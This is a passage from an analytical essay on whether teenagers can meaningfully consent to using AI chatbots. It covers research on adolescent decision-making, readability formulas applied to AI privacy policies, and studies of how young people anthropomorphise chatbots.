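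In the largest study of the difference, *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries in Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe. They measured cognitive capacity, which supports cold cognition, with tests of memory and verbal fluency, such as repeating strings of digits backwards and producing as many words as possible in a minute. To measure psychosocial maturity, which matters more for hot cognition, they asked how well participants resisted their friends' influence and whether they would wait for a larger reward. They also recorded whether participants learned to avoid the losing decks in a gambling game, and how long they paused before their first move in a puzzle.

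Icenogle and colleagues found that cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 and changed little after about 16, while psychosocial maturity was still rising after 18. They call this difference a "maturity gap" and propose two legal age limits. The lower, perhaps 16, would cover decisions people can make without pressure or strong emotion, and the higher, at 18 or later, would cover the rest.

The results for cognitive capacity were more consistent across countries than those for psychosocial maturity. Cognitive capacity levelled off at around 16 in most of the countries, with Jordan the clearest exception. Psychosocial maturity followed no significant age pattern in Jordan or Kenya, and in Colombia it declined after the mid-20s. The study compared different people at each age rather than following the same people as they grew up. Participants made no consent decisions in the tests, so the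 limit of 16 depends on the assumption that memory and verbal fluency are a fair guide to the reasoning that consent requires.

That assumption may set the limit too high. A person doesn't need an adult's memory to understand a short explanation. This would explain how 12-year-olds can pass a consent interview while their memory is still improving.

Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues illustrate the maturity gap with the story of Elsa, a girl with diabetes. At 10 she knew so much about her insulin pump that her parents only needed to supervise. At 12 she changed schools, hid the illness from her new friends and often took the pump off. She was friendly and apologetic with her doctor and promised to do better, but at 14 she ended up in intensive care. She still knew everything she had known at 10, but now she had to act on it in front of other people.

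Some writers think cases like Elsa's should count against teenagers' consent in general. *The mature minor* (2013) argues that people over 14 can see how a choice leads to its consequences but can't weigh those consequences realistically, because they overrate short-term benefits and underrate long-term risks. It recommends that doctors presume minors are immature decision-makers unless there is evidence otherwise, and cites teenagers' high rates of violence, injury and serious car accidents as support. Most of these happen in hot situations, so they are poor evidence about how a 15-year-old decides in a doctor's office with a parent and a week to think. *Let science decide the voting age*, an article in New Scientist, lists informed consent to treatment and research among the decisions that depend on cold cognition.

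### From the clinic to the phone

Agreeing to use a chatbot may also be a cold decision, depending on when it happens and who is there. In the Dutch heart study, a social worker first phoned the parents to find out how the child had reacted to news of the disease. A genetic counsellor or doctor then went through the test, the treatments and the drawbacks with parent and child. Nobody judged whether the child could decide until after this conversation. Hein and colleagues think decisions about joining research are usually cold because patients hear the information more than once, have time to consider it and talk it over with their parents.

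Elizabeth Cauffman, a psychologist at UC Irvine who co-wrote an earlier American study of the maturity gap, trusts teenagers with medical decisions for much the same reason. These decisions "rarely are made on the spur of the moment", she says, and adults are often involved.

Signing up for a chatbot has none of these features. Hanna signed up in a few seconds, with her algebra homework waiting, and nobody asked her to explain anything back. She wasn't upset, so it was hardly a hot decision. But cold cognition only helps people who stop and think, and the sign-up screen gave her no reason to.

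The night before a test, when she wrote about her parents' arguments, she was frightened and probably tired, and she wanted an answer at once. That state is much closer to what psychologists mean by hot cognition, and it was when she revealed the most. So the studies that found teenagers competent apply least to the moments when a chatbot user most needs that competence. Icenogle's study doesn't fill this gap, because a gambling game and a questionnaire about friends don't measure what a distressed person will confide.

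In one way, the comparison with medicine favors the chatbot, because the facts about a chatbot can be much simpler than those about a trial in which neither doctor nor patient knows who is getting the real drug. Most of the children in Hein's study faced a trial of that kind or one with a placebo, and the majority still passed. A 13-year-old who can understand such a trial can presumably understand the sentence "People may read some of your chats." If so, teenagers who misunderstand a chatbot mostly lack an explanation and time to think about it, both of which a company can provide.

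A teenager could also decide at a calm moment whether the assistant should remember what she tells it about her family, and the product could keep to that decision when she is upset. Her late-night messages would be no more considered, but they would have fewer consequences. The standard also calls for a reminder when she starts to confide in the assistant, but no study described so far shows how much of that reminder an upset teenager would take in.

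### What a consent interview can miss

A child considering a clinical trial can look at a picture of the scanner and ask whether the needle will hurt, but Hanna can't see a company train a model on her messages, and she might not find out if it harmed her. In *Why is it hard to make progress in assessing children's decision-making competence?*, Hein, Troost and colleagues (2015) cite research suggesting that people generally can't fully appreciate the long-term consequences of their choices until they are 21. This seems to conflict with the same team's finding of competence at 11. The difference may arise partly because their interview asks about consequences a clinician has just described. It is harder for a teenager to imagine the consequences herself, so an explanation for teenagers should describe a specific one, such as a stranger reading what she wrote last night.

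Another difficulty is that children may pass every test of reasoning and still decide on the basis of values they later abandon. Hein and colleagues call these "immature values", and admit that their study counted too many children as competent if its experts failed to notice such values. Joel might not mind today that a company keeps what he wrote about being gay, but he might mind very much at 25, in a job where colleagues would treat him differently. Adults change their minds too, and nobody thinks this cancels their consent. Joel is likely to change more than most adults, which is a reason to make his choices easy to reverse and to ask him again later, but not a good reason to ignore them.

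Critics also object that the MacCAT interviews favour people who reason aloud. The philosopher Louis Charland argues that the interviews rarely take enough account of emotions and values, which can distort a decision even when a patient's logic is sound. Appelbaum accepts that emotions help people to process information, but wants evidence that they can be measured before they are added to the list. One study that Marino reviewed suggests that the existing interview detects some of the distortion Charland describes. The study compared 35 girls in hospital with anorexia and 40 healthy girls of similar intelligence. The two groups understood the information equally well, but the girls with anorexia did worse on most of the questions about reasoning.

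Some evidence suggests that skill with words helps. Billick and colleagues found that, among 23 young inpatients, those with higher reading and vocabulary scores also did better on the competence test. This is partly because older children know more words, and Hein's team found a link with intelligence even though they measured it without using language. Still, any test that relies on spoken answers will tend to underrate a teenager who understands more than he can express, and to overrate a fluent one. A chatbot that asked users to type an explanation of what they had agreed to would have the same problem.

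### Age limits or individual assessment

Teenagers of the same age differ considerably in maturity. In Icenogle's study, age explained only about 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity, so some 14-year-olds may well have more self-restraint than some 20-year-olds. Looking grown-up isn't a reliable sign of maturity either. *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence* reports that, among adolescents of the same age, those with more mature skeletons had better working memory and quicker thinking. But *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index*, a study that followed 141 young people from early to late adolescence, found that boys in advanced puberty had weaker self-control than others their age and took more risks. A teenager who looks grown-up may therefore understand a notice quickly but still be more likely to ignore it.

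Any fixed age limit will therefore exclude some people who are competent to consent and include some who aren't. Hein and colleagues still defend fixed limits, because age is easy to check and predicts competence fairly well. Relying on a doctor's intuition would be worse, because doctors' intuitions about competence often depend on what they think of the patient's decision. Most Canadian provinces and Switzerland let capable patients of any age consent to treatment, but someone has to assess whether they are capable.

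Hein and colleagues propose a compromise for medical research. From age 12 until adulthood, both the child and the parents would have to consent. Between 10 and 12, and for older children whose condition affects their thinking, a clinician would assess each child individually.

Chatbot companies couldn't copy this exactly, because they can't interview every new user for 20 minutes. An automated assessment would be cheaper, but it would have to collect more information about young people to decide whether they could agree to having information collected. It would be more practical to use age to decide who may sign up and how the product explains itself, and then check whether each teenager has understood the few facts that matter most. If a teenager hadn't understood them, the product would need to explain them better, because otherwise the company would be shutting people out for its own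 bad explanation.

### What the evidence supports at 11, 13, 16 and 18

At 11, many children can make a real decision about a specific proposal if an adult explains it in simple language, gives them time and stays with them. The evidence comes from a single Dutch study, in which some 11-year-olds did not manage this. This evidence would justify asking for an 11-year-old's own agreement as well as a parent's before the child uses an assistant, but not leaving the child to work out a privacy policy.

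This research shows no particular change at 13, OpenAI's minimum age for using ChatGPT. A typical 13-year-old can probably understand the five points of the standard for chatbots, since they are no harder than what younger patients have understood. Appreciation is more doubtful, because the South African results suggest that children under 14 still find abstract reasons harder. Tapping "Agree" is therefore weak evidence that a 13-year-old has given informed consent, but the same 13-year-old could give it after a short explanation with examples from their own life.

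By 16, most people's memory and verbal fluency are close to adult levels, and a calm, well-informed 16-year-old has about as good a claim to decide as an adult. Hein and colleagues also report that between 15 and 17, people become much better at knowing their own strengths and limits as decision-makers. A 16-year-old may be able to predict that she will say more at midnight than she would want to, and choose her settings accordingly. She will still be more likely than an adult to ignore that prediction at the time.

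People change little psychologically when they reach the legal boundary of 18. In the United States, psychosocial maturity rises through the teenage years and levels off only in the 20s, so an 18-year-old who confides in a chatbot after a break-up is in much the same position as a 17-year-old. If a company thinks a reminder is worth showing to a 17-year-old, it has no good developmental reason to remove it when that user turns 18.

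## Measuring how hard an explanation is to read

Hanna could probably understand what OpenAI does with her messages if a patient adult explained it to her, but she has only a document. To judge whether someone her age could read it, researchers usually apply a readability formula, which estimates reading difficulty from surface features such as sentence and word length. Software can apply a formula to thousands of documents in an afternoon without needing any readers. This is probably why there is much more research on how hard privacy policies look than on what people learn from them.

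### What the formulas count

Most studies of policies use the Flesch-Kincaid formula. It turns two averages into a grade level, the US school year at which it predicts pupils can read the text:

grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

American 13-year-olds are usually in grade 7 or 8, and 17-year-olds in grade 11 or 12. Grades above 12 correspond to years at university. Making the average sentence ten words longer raises a text's grade level by about four, and so does adding a syllable to every third word.

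The constants come from research for the US Navy, whose manuals were too hard for many of the sailors who had to use them. *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues, 1975) reports tests of 531 sailors, mostly recent high-school graduates with less than six months' service. Each sailor took a standard reading test that gave them a reading grade. They also read passages from training manuals, on subjects such as preheating metal for welding, and tried to fill in every fifth word, which the researchers had replaced with a blank. Filling in the blanks requires some understanding of the passage, so the researchers could test comprehension without writing questions.

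A passage counted as grade 9 if half the sailors who read at grade 9 filled in at least 35% of the blanks correctly. Earlier research had found this about as demanding as scoring 75% on a multiple-choice test. After grading 18 passages, the team used regression, a statistical method for finding the best-fitting weights, to predict the grades from sentence and word length.

A score of 8 therefore means that about half the people who read at eighth-grade level are predicted to reach a passable standard. A company that aims for grade 8 because its youngest users are in grade 8 should expect many of them to fall short of that standard, even if the formula is right. The formula will often be wrong. Kincaid and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.70 between earlier formulas and schoolchildren's comprehension scores, so those formulas explained only about half the variation. The Navy's version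 is also based on just 18 passages from technical manuals, none of them contracts, and was not tested on 13-year-olds.

The Dale-Chall formula handles vocabulary differently. Edgar Dale and Jeanne Chall compiled a list of about 3,000 words that at least 80% of American fourth-graders, who are 9 or 10, knew. Any word missing from the list counts as difficult:

score = 0.1579 × (percentage of difficult words) + 0.0496 × (words per sentence), plus 3.6365 if more than 5% of the words are difficult

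A table then converts the score into grades. The list correctly treats the familiar word "grandmother" as easy and the less familiar "waive" as hard. The Flesch-Kincaid formula does the reverse because it judges words by their length.

### One sentence about training

A privacy policy might contain this sentence: "We may use the content you provide to improve our models, unless you opt out." It has 15 words and 20 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 0.39 × 15 + 11.8 × (20 ÷ 15) − 15.59, or 6.0. An 11-year-old should be able to read it.

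Hanna, who is 14, can read the words aloud. But she thinks of "content" as what people post on YouTube, and may not realize it includes a message about her parents' arguments. "Improve our models" is a euphemism for training a language model on that message. "Opt out" means that the company has turned this on by default and she has to find the setting to turn it off. The word "may" leaves her unsure whether the company does this at all.

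Dale-Chall gives a more realistic estimate of the sentence's difficulty. Four of the 15 words ("content", "provide", "models" and "opt") are not on its word list, so the sentence scores 8.6, which corresponds to grade 11 or 12 and is at least five grades above the Flesch-Kincaid result. Neither formula is reliable on a text this short, since one difficult word more or less would change the Dale-Chall score by a whole point. Dale-Chall also doesn't count "improve" as difficult, because fourth-graders know the word, but they know it from school reports, where it has nothing to do with training a language model.

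A writer who wants a better score can easily get one, as these versions of the sentence show.

| Wording | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|
| We may use the content you provide to improve our models, unless you opt out. | 6.0 |
| We may use the content you provide. It improves our models. You can opt out. | 1.3 |
| We use what you type, including anything about your family, to build new versions of this chatbot, unless you switch that off in Settings. | 11.0 |
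| We use what you type to build new versions of this chatbot. That includes anything you tell it about your family. You can switch this off in Settings. | 3.6 |

The grade 1 version would meet any reading-level target, but Hanna learns slightly less from it than from the original, because it drops the word "unless", which connected opting out with the use of her content. The version that mentions her family scores five grades harder than the original. Splitting that version into three sentences lowers its score by seven grades without changing the facts. The split version is probably a bit easier to read, but it isn't seven school years easier.

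### How hard the policies are

The best figures for AI companies come from *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected privacy documents from 11 providers and scored 74 successive versions of nine providers' main policies. They left out Google's and Meta's main policies because those cover everything the companies do.

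The median Flesch-Kincaid grade was 14.77 in 2023, 15.66 in 2024 and 15.74 in the first eight months of 2025. These grades correspond to the reading level of someone well into a university degree. Earlier research on ordinary software and websites found medians of 11.9 in 2000 and 13.2 in 2019.

The rise since 2023 is less certain than the reading level itself, because it is only about one grade and the mix of companies changed from year to year. OpenAI accounts for 22 of the 74 versions and ByteDance for one, and all three of Alibaba's date from 2025.

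Policies have also grown longer. The AI policies averaged 3,346 words, about 50% more than the average for general software in 2019. OpenAI's versions averaged 2,797 words and xAI's 5,646. At 200 words a minute, Hanna would need about 17 minutes to read the average policy. She would then have to follow the links, because many of the policies leave details such as model training to separate documents. Anthropic had 24 help articles on privacy when Tao and colleagues counted.

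Products for young people have had the same problem for years. *Privacy Policies for Apps Targeted Toward Youth* (2018) examined 64 policies for popular apps selected in 2016. Some of the apps, such as Gmail and a flashlight, weren't specifically for young people, but the sample also included Snapchat, Instagram and Minecraft. The policies had an average reading grade of 12.78 and an average length of 2,425 words. The easiest, for a cooking game named Papa's Freezeria To Go, scored 8.5, and the hardest, for a Disney game based on *Frozen*, scored 17.1.

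Each of these grades is the average of three formulas, Flesch-Kincaid, Gunning Fog and SMOG. The last two rely on counting words of three or more syllables. The three formulas often disagreed. Snapchat's policy scored 10.8 on SMOG, 12.2 on Flesch-Kincaid and 14.6 on Gunning Fog, so it suited a 16-year-old or a second-year university student, depending on the formula. A gap of one or two grades between two companies' policies therefore means very little, especially if different researchers measured them.

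More recent work on social media has found no improvement. In *Do Teens Understand What They're Agreeing to on Insta, TikTok, and X*, Muguiro, Méndez-Suárez and colleagues (2026) compared the policies of Meta, TikTok and X with developmental norms for ages 13 to 17. The companies had moved towards simpler, more standardised disclosures, but the policies still required university-level reading and contained more difficult words than the norms allow for. The vocabulary finding is useful because it doesn't depend on sentence length, which a company could reduce just by splitting sentences.

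*Social media fine print may restrict users' right to sue, analysis shows* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Harvard researchers applied Flesch-Kincaid to a much larger collection of privacy policies, from 2016 to 2025, and similarly found that about 86% now need college-level reading. Terms of service are no easier to read. *Did we really consent to this?*, a report by the campaign group Reset.Tech Australia on ten platforms open to 13-year-olds, put nine sets of terms at university level and the tenth at late high school level.

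Muguiro and colleagues conclude that a single written policy can't be both legally complete and comprehensible to adolescents, and that companies should redesign their explanations or lawmakers should reconsider the minimum age for digital consent. The first conclusion is convincing, but the scores are weaker support for changing the age limit. They measure the explanations companies wrote, and a 13-year-old who can't understand those might understand clearer ones.

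### How well teenagers read

A text's reading level is useful only when compared with how well its readers can read, and many teenagers read poorly. In the 2024 National Assessment of Educational Progress, the main national test of American pupils, 33% of eighth-graders scored below the "Basic" level in reading and 30% reached "Proficient". Twelfth-graders, most of them 17 or 18, did little better against the standards for their own grade, with 32% below Basic and 35% reaching Proficient. Weak reading is similarly common outside the United States. In the 2022 round of PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, about a quarter of pupils across the OECD countries fell short of Level 2, at which a pupil can identify the main idea of a moderately long text.

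Neither test reports a Flesch-Kincaid grade, so one number can't be subtracted from the other. "Proficient" is also well above what most people mean by reading at grade level. But students in a grade don't necessarily read at that level. The 3,565 recruits the Navy tested in June 1974 read at grade 9.8 on average, though most sailors of that period had finished high school. *Privacy Policies for Apps Targeted Toward Youth* puts the average American adult's reading level at grade 8.

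The gap is so wide that it hardly matters how crude the formulas are. An AI company's policy that scores nearly grade 16 is about eight grades above a typical 13-year-old's school year and about four above a 17-year-old's. Even if the formula exaggerated the difficulty by three grades, the policy would still be too hard for most people of either age. Hanlon and Jones (2023), who added measures of reading fluency to the usual formulas, also judged that the length and difficulty of Meta's and Twitter's policies made it unlikely that all users, especially minors, could understand what they were consenting to.

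### Whether simpler text improves understanding

Experiments offer little evidence that lowering a policy's grade-level score improves comprehension, so the obvious remedy of rewriting it at grade 8 may not work.

Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, tested the assumption directly. They took eight passages from a standard reading test, with an average reading level of grade 11.3, and rewrote each in three ways. Simpler words lowered the average to 9.6, simpler sentences to 7.7, and both together to 5.5. They followed the usual advice for clear writing, such as choosing familiar words and direct sentences, rather than just chopping up the text to get a lower score on the formula.

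Navy recruits then read the passages in five experiments. The researchers varied the time allowed, the kind of test, and whether readers could look at the passage while answering. Lowering a passage's reading level by six grades made no practical difference to comprehension for good or poor readers.

The one exception was that weaker readers who had to answer from memory understood more when the researchers had simplified the words but not the sentences, which was the version that changed the score least. A single success among so many comparisons could be luck, and it is odd that simplifying both words and sentences didn't help the same readers. If the result is real, it is good news for people who write sign-up screens, since users have to remember a notice after it has gone.

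Earlier studies had similar results. Duffy and U'Ren describe one in which cutting the average sentence from 38.6 words to 15.4 barely affected comprehension, and another in which readers gained nothing from having technical material written four grades below their reading level. In a third, researchers taught pupils the hard words beforehand without changing the text. Their knowledge of these words rose by 20%, but they understood the text no better.

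Duffy and U'Ren suggest that the formulas predict comprehension because a conscientious writer who uses plain words and short sentences also organises the material well, gives examples and explains how one point leads to the next. Short sentences would then be a sign of good writing rather than the reason readers understand it. If so, an editor who only shortens the sentences in a badly organised policy improves its readability score without fixing the poor organisation that makes it hard to follow.

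However, Kincaid and colleagues cite an Air Force study that traced many costly mistakes to difficult instructions, with harder instructions producing more mistakes. But harder instructions may also describe harder jobs. George Klare, a leading researcher on readability, argued that many experiments found no benefit from easier text because their readers were highly motivated, knew the subject or had plenty of time. A teenager signing up for a chatbot at homework time has none of these advantages, so if Klare is right, easier text should help her. But Duffy and U'Ren chose unfamiliar topics and poorly motivated readers for this reason.

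Research on consent forms gives little support to the idea that reducing a text from grade 16 to grade 8 does a lot for understanding, even if reducing one from grade 11 to grade 5 does little. In 1998 Terry Davis and colleagues compared a standard form for a cancer trial, at grade 16, with a simplified one at grade 7. Their 183 adult readers found the simplified form easier to read, but they answered 58% of the questions about it correctly, against 56% for the standard form. In 2004 James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed trials of ways to improve consent and found that better forms significantly raised understanding in six of 15 trials. A better form can therefore raise understanding, but simplifying a form doesn't guarantee that it will.

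An experiment with privacy notices also produced a null result. Omri Ben-Shahar, one of the two law professors who argue that mandatory disclosure mostly fails, ran it with Adam Chilton and published it in 2016. They showed adults a privacy notice, then asked them for intimate details about their sexual behaviour. Some saw a notice simplified according to the standard advice, and some saw a short warning label. Neither improved comprehension much or made people noticeably more careful about what they revealed.

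These readers were mostly adults, and none of the experiments concerned an AI assistant. Teenagers might gain more than adults because more of them struggle with the original, but the evidence doesn't show this yet. A company that has moved its policy from grade 16 to grade 8 can't assume that its young users now understand it. Davis's result is a particular reason for caution, because people who find a form easy may also believe they have understood it.

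### What the formulas miss

A formula that uses only word and sentence length gives a sentence the same score when its words are put in reverse order. "Out opt you unless, models our improve to provide you content the use may we" scores grade 6.0, the same as the original. *Human Factors and Behavioral Science*, a paper on technical documents, states more generally that formulas predict difficulty caused by a writer's style, but not by content, organisation or format.

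For an AI assistant's explanations, the most serious omission from readability formulas is background knowledge. "We train on your chats" has five one-syllable words and a Flesch-Kincaid grade of −1.8, which would suit a child two or three years too young for school. But to understand it, a reader has to know what training a model involves and that "we" means the company, not the chatbot. A teenager who doesn't know this needs another sentence or an example, which makes the notice longer and may well make its score worse.

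Readability formulas also don't detect vague wording, which often improves the score. Applied Social Media Lab's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), a student project at Harvard, gives the example "We collect data", which scores about grade 5 but conveys almost no information. The project measures how policies divide power between company and user, for instance by counting phrases such as "we may" and "in our sole discretion". Its preliminary results suggest that a short, simple document can still give a company sweeping authority.

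In the AI policies that Tao and colleagues studied, about 75% of sentences in 2025 contained at least one vague word, such as "might" or "sometimes", down from 81% in 2023. Some of this vagueness is lazy or evasive, but a company that operates under many countries' laws and changes its product every few weeks also struggles to promise anything exact. Tao and colleagues point out that companies may add technical terms to make a policy less vague, which makes it harder to read. Counting vague words also doesn't distinguish honest uses from evasive ones. "People may read some of your chats" is accurate if reviewers see only a sample, and removing "may" would make it less accurate.

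Lawyers' noun phrases also make their prose hard to read. Samples (2024), in *Law and Linguistics of Social Platform TOUs*, examined 195 contracts for 75 apps and paid particular attention to these phrases. "Third-party data retention obligations", for example, has no verbs, so the reader has to work out who is keeping what and who has to do something about it. According to an Oxford Law Blogs (2023) account of this research, the usual readability formulas measure little beyond the length of sentences and words. They would count the long words in that phrase but miss the difficulty caused by the lack of verbs.

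A readability score doesn't depend on the order of the information, though the order can affect whether anyone sees the part that matters. If Joel's company moved the paragraph about human reviewers from the end of its policy to the top, the policy's grade level would stay the same.

A document's total length doesn't affect its reading-level score, though the length of its sentences does. *Privacy Policies for Apps Targeted Toward Youth* gives two examples. The policy for Plague Inc, a strategy game, had 140 words and scored grade 12.4, while the policy for a version of the Game of Life had 8,290 words and scored 12.6. The scores are nearly the same, but a determined 14-year-old with a dictionary could get through the first policy in a few minutes and would need most of an evening for the second.

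Breaking up a dense paragraph into a bulleted list can make it easier for teenagers to read but worsen its readability score. Software finds sentences by looking for full stops, so it may count a list without them as one long sentence. Researchers therefore have to assess layout separately. *Privacy policies for FDA-authorized or FDA-recognized digital therapeutics* measured the reading grade of policies for 36 medical apps and devices, and rated the policies' structure and design on a separate scale. All 36 policies scored above grade 8, with an average of 16.4.

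Readability formulas are still useful for catching bad drafts. If a notice for 13-year-olds scores at grade 14, something is wrong with it, and the writer can find this out in a second for free. But a low score only means that the words and sentences are short, so someone still has to ask teenagers what they think the notice means.

In 2017, the Growing Up Digital Taskforce, set up by the Children's Commissioner for England, gave a small group of teenagers and younger children Instagram's terms of use, which ran to more than 5,000 words and scored at a postgraduate reading level. After 20 minutes, one 13-year-old asked, "Are you sure this is necessary?", according to Dawn's *Rewriting Instagram's Legalese*. Those who finished said they had understood very little about their privacy.

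The task force then produced a much shorter version that used plain language and kept only the few points a young user was thought likely to care about. Morris (2017), who reported on the exercise for Fortune, called the panel small and unscientific, and nobody measured how much of the new version the children understood. But many of them disliked what it told them about Instagram, which suggests they understood it better than the original.

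## Explaining that the assistant is not a person

A teenager can know that a program writes the assistant's replies and still feel that the assistant likes her or would worry about her. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, which means attributing human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that isn't human. It makes the fact that a program writes the replies hard to explain well, even though this looks like the easiest of the standard's five points and many teenagers would say they already knew it.

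### What young people believe, by age

Even young children don't usually mistake a chatbot for a person. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), children made up stories with a chatbot, with a parent, and with both together. Their answers were consistent with earlier findings that children of that age think people have richer minds than robots do. Some thought the chatbot could see or hear, which is not entirely wrong, since an app with a microphone does receive sound. The children who thought this showed more activity in part of the brain that people use to think about other minds when they were alone with the chatbot, and less when a parent joined in.

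*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies of under-18s published between 2022 and 2025. It describes a "dual consciousness", in which children know that the chatbot is a machine but play along with it as a companion. When a conversation broke down, some children made up a human reason for it. The review also sets out a theory that children first treat AI as a social partner, then learn what it is useful for, and only later reason about how it works. In this theory, surprises such as an invented fact push them from one stage to the next. If so, a strange answer is a good moment for a parent or teacher to explain what the assistant is.

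Older children seem less inclined to humanise machines, according to research cited in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026). But the same research found that they were more likely to trust the information a machine gave them.

Teenagers are divided about how human their chatbots seem. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in late 2025. Asked about a chatbot they often used, 46% of the Americans called it machinelike and 40% called it humanlike. The French teenagers answered similarly, but 54% of the Brazilians chose humanlike. At least two-thirds of the teenagers described their chatbot as warm. Among the Americans, 46% of boys and 33% of girls saw chatbots as potential friends.

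These answers don't show how many teenagers think a chatbot has feelings, because a teenager who calls one "humanlike" or "warm" could just be describing the way it writes.

Teenagers' own words are similarly ambiguous. In *AI Is Turning Too Human*, Zhu (2026) analysed 11,083 posts about AI from the Reddit forum r/teenagers. One poster wrote that ChatGPT "got mad at me" and asked, "Are they gaining consciousness?" Another objected when ChatGPT answered "Same", as if it were a person. Zhu warns that such posts don't necessarily express a literal belief. Their share of the discussion also shrank between 2023 and 2026, partly because posts on other subjects, such as whether images were real, became more common.

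Confiding in AI becomes more common with age. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March survey of 1,204 Americans, 29% of AI users aged 9 to 12 had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 39% of those aged 13 to 15 and 48% of those aged 16 and 17. If older teenagers are also the least likely to think of a chatbot as human, knowing what it is doesn't stop them from confiding in it.

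### Knowing it is software and feeling cared for

Most people don't need a label to recognise a chatbot. In an experiment described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), about 1,500 people talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them. Some saw a label beforehand identifying it as AI. Of the 509 people who saw no label or other disclosure, 98% still said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. (Nearly 30% of them also said they had seen a label, so a user's memory of having seen a notice isn't worth much.)

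People who know that an assistant is not a person can still become attached to it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, cites research showing that quick replies, personal details and memory can produce attachment in users who understand that the system is artificial. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that people gave these conversations emotional significance despite knowing they were talking to an AI.

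This isn't irrational. People cry over characters in novels without thinking the characters exist. But unlike a novel, an assistant can ask a user how her day went and give a reply that fits her answer. One teenage poster in Zhu's study had repeatedly gone to ChatGPT and Gemini for emotional support and had felt praised and appreciated, but concluded that it was "just artificial connection", like "talking to a mirror".

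In the Common Sense Media survey, a quarter of the young people who had discussed their feelings with AI said it sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do. That is about 9% of all the AI users surveyed. It would be a mistake to correct these teenagers by telling them the assistant is a computer program. They may be comparing it with a distracted parent or an unkind friend, and the program may well have given the more useful reply that time.

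How human a chatbot seems to someone may affect their relationships with other people. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Chatting had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. But within the chatbot group, people who most wanted company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a bigger effect on their dealings with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano think that wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as more humanlike, which in turn increases the effect. That is plausible, but they did not randomise how human the chatbot seemed, so some other trait of the participants could explain the pattern.

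The distinction matters for consent because it matches the difference between understanding and appreciation. Hanna understands that ChatGPT is software if she says so when asked. To appreciate it, she also has to see that a kind reply to her message about her parents' arguments doesn't mean someone is worried about her.

### Two ways to answer a teenager who felt ignored

The most direct evidence on how to tell young people that an assistant is not a person comes from *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), a study of 284 parent-child pairs in the United States, recruited through an online research platform. The children were aged 11 to 15, with an average age of 13. Among them, 94% had used an AI chatbot and 58% had used a companion app.

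Each parent and child read two conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project. The researchers generated both with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, and matched them for length, at 175 and 179 words. Both chatbots were supportive and encouraged the student to raise the matter with the group.

In the "relational" conversation, the chatbot spoke like a friend. It told the student "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime", said it was proud, and promised, "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the "transparent" conversation, it first said that AI doesn't experience feelings, then talked about what "many students" feel and what "research shows". It never used the word "I".

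Parents were more cautious than their children, but most of them didn't choose the transparent chatbot, which said it had no feelings. Among participants who chose one chatbot or liked both equally, 66.8% of the adolescents and 53.4% of the parents preferred the relational one, while 13.8% of the adolescents and 28.8% of the parents preferred the transparent one. The rest liked both equally. These percentages leave out 31 adolescents and 19 parents who weren't sure or didn't want to chat with either one. When they are included, about 60% of the adolescents and half of the parents chose the relational chatbot.

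The adolescents also rated each chatbot on scales from 1 to 5.

| Average rating by adolescents | Relational | Transparent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Humanlike | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeable | 4.39 | 3.78 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

All the gaps were statistically significant except the one for helpfulness. Age made no detectable difference to how human the chatbots seemed, but boys found the relational chatbot more humanlike and trustworthy than girls did, and felt closer to it.

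Kim and colleagues also compared the adolescents who preferred each style. Parents rated family relationships on a scale where 50 is average, and adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot scored 46.6, compared with 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent one. Those who preferred the relational chatbot were also more stressed and anxious, but not significantly more depressed. The young people most drawn to a chatbot that says "I care" may therefore be those who have the fewest people to tell them that. The comparison is tentative because only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent style. It also can't show whether unhappiness draws people to relational chatbots or something else explains both.

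### What the experiment leaves open

The participants judged someone else's conversation about a fairly mild problem. A 12-year-old who likes "I've got your back" when reading it might find it irritating after several evenings of use, or might come to depend on it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and call for studies of repeated, live conversations.

The two conversations differed in more than honesty. The transparent chatbot was more impersonal, and a reader who disliked "Research shows clearly sharing feelings can help improve teamwork" may have been reacting to the lecture rather than to the statement that AI has no feelings. The student also called the day "awful" in one version but said it "wasn't good" in the other. The experiment therefore can't show that adolescents dislike being told the truth, and several of them wrote that they appreciated the transparent chatbot's honesty.

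The adolescents rated how human the chatbot seemed, but nobody asked them what they thought it was. They rated whether it seemed fake or realistic, machine-like or human-like, artificial or lifelike, and unaware or aware, and whether it communicated well. Four of those five items could apply to a well-written film character. An adolescent could give the relational chatbot the highest scores while knowing it was software, so the transparent chatbot's lower scores don't show that anyone understood it better.

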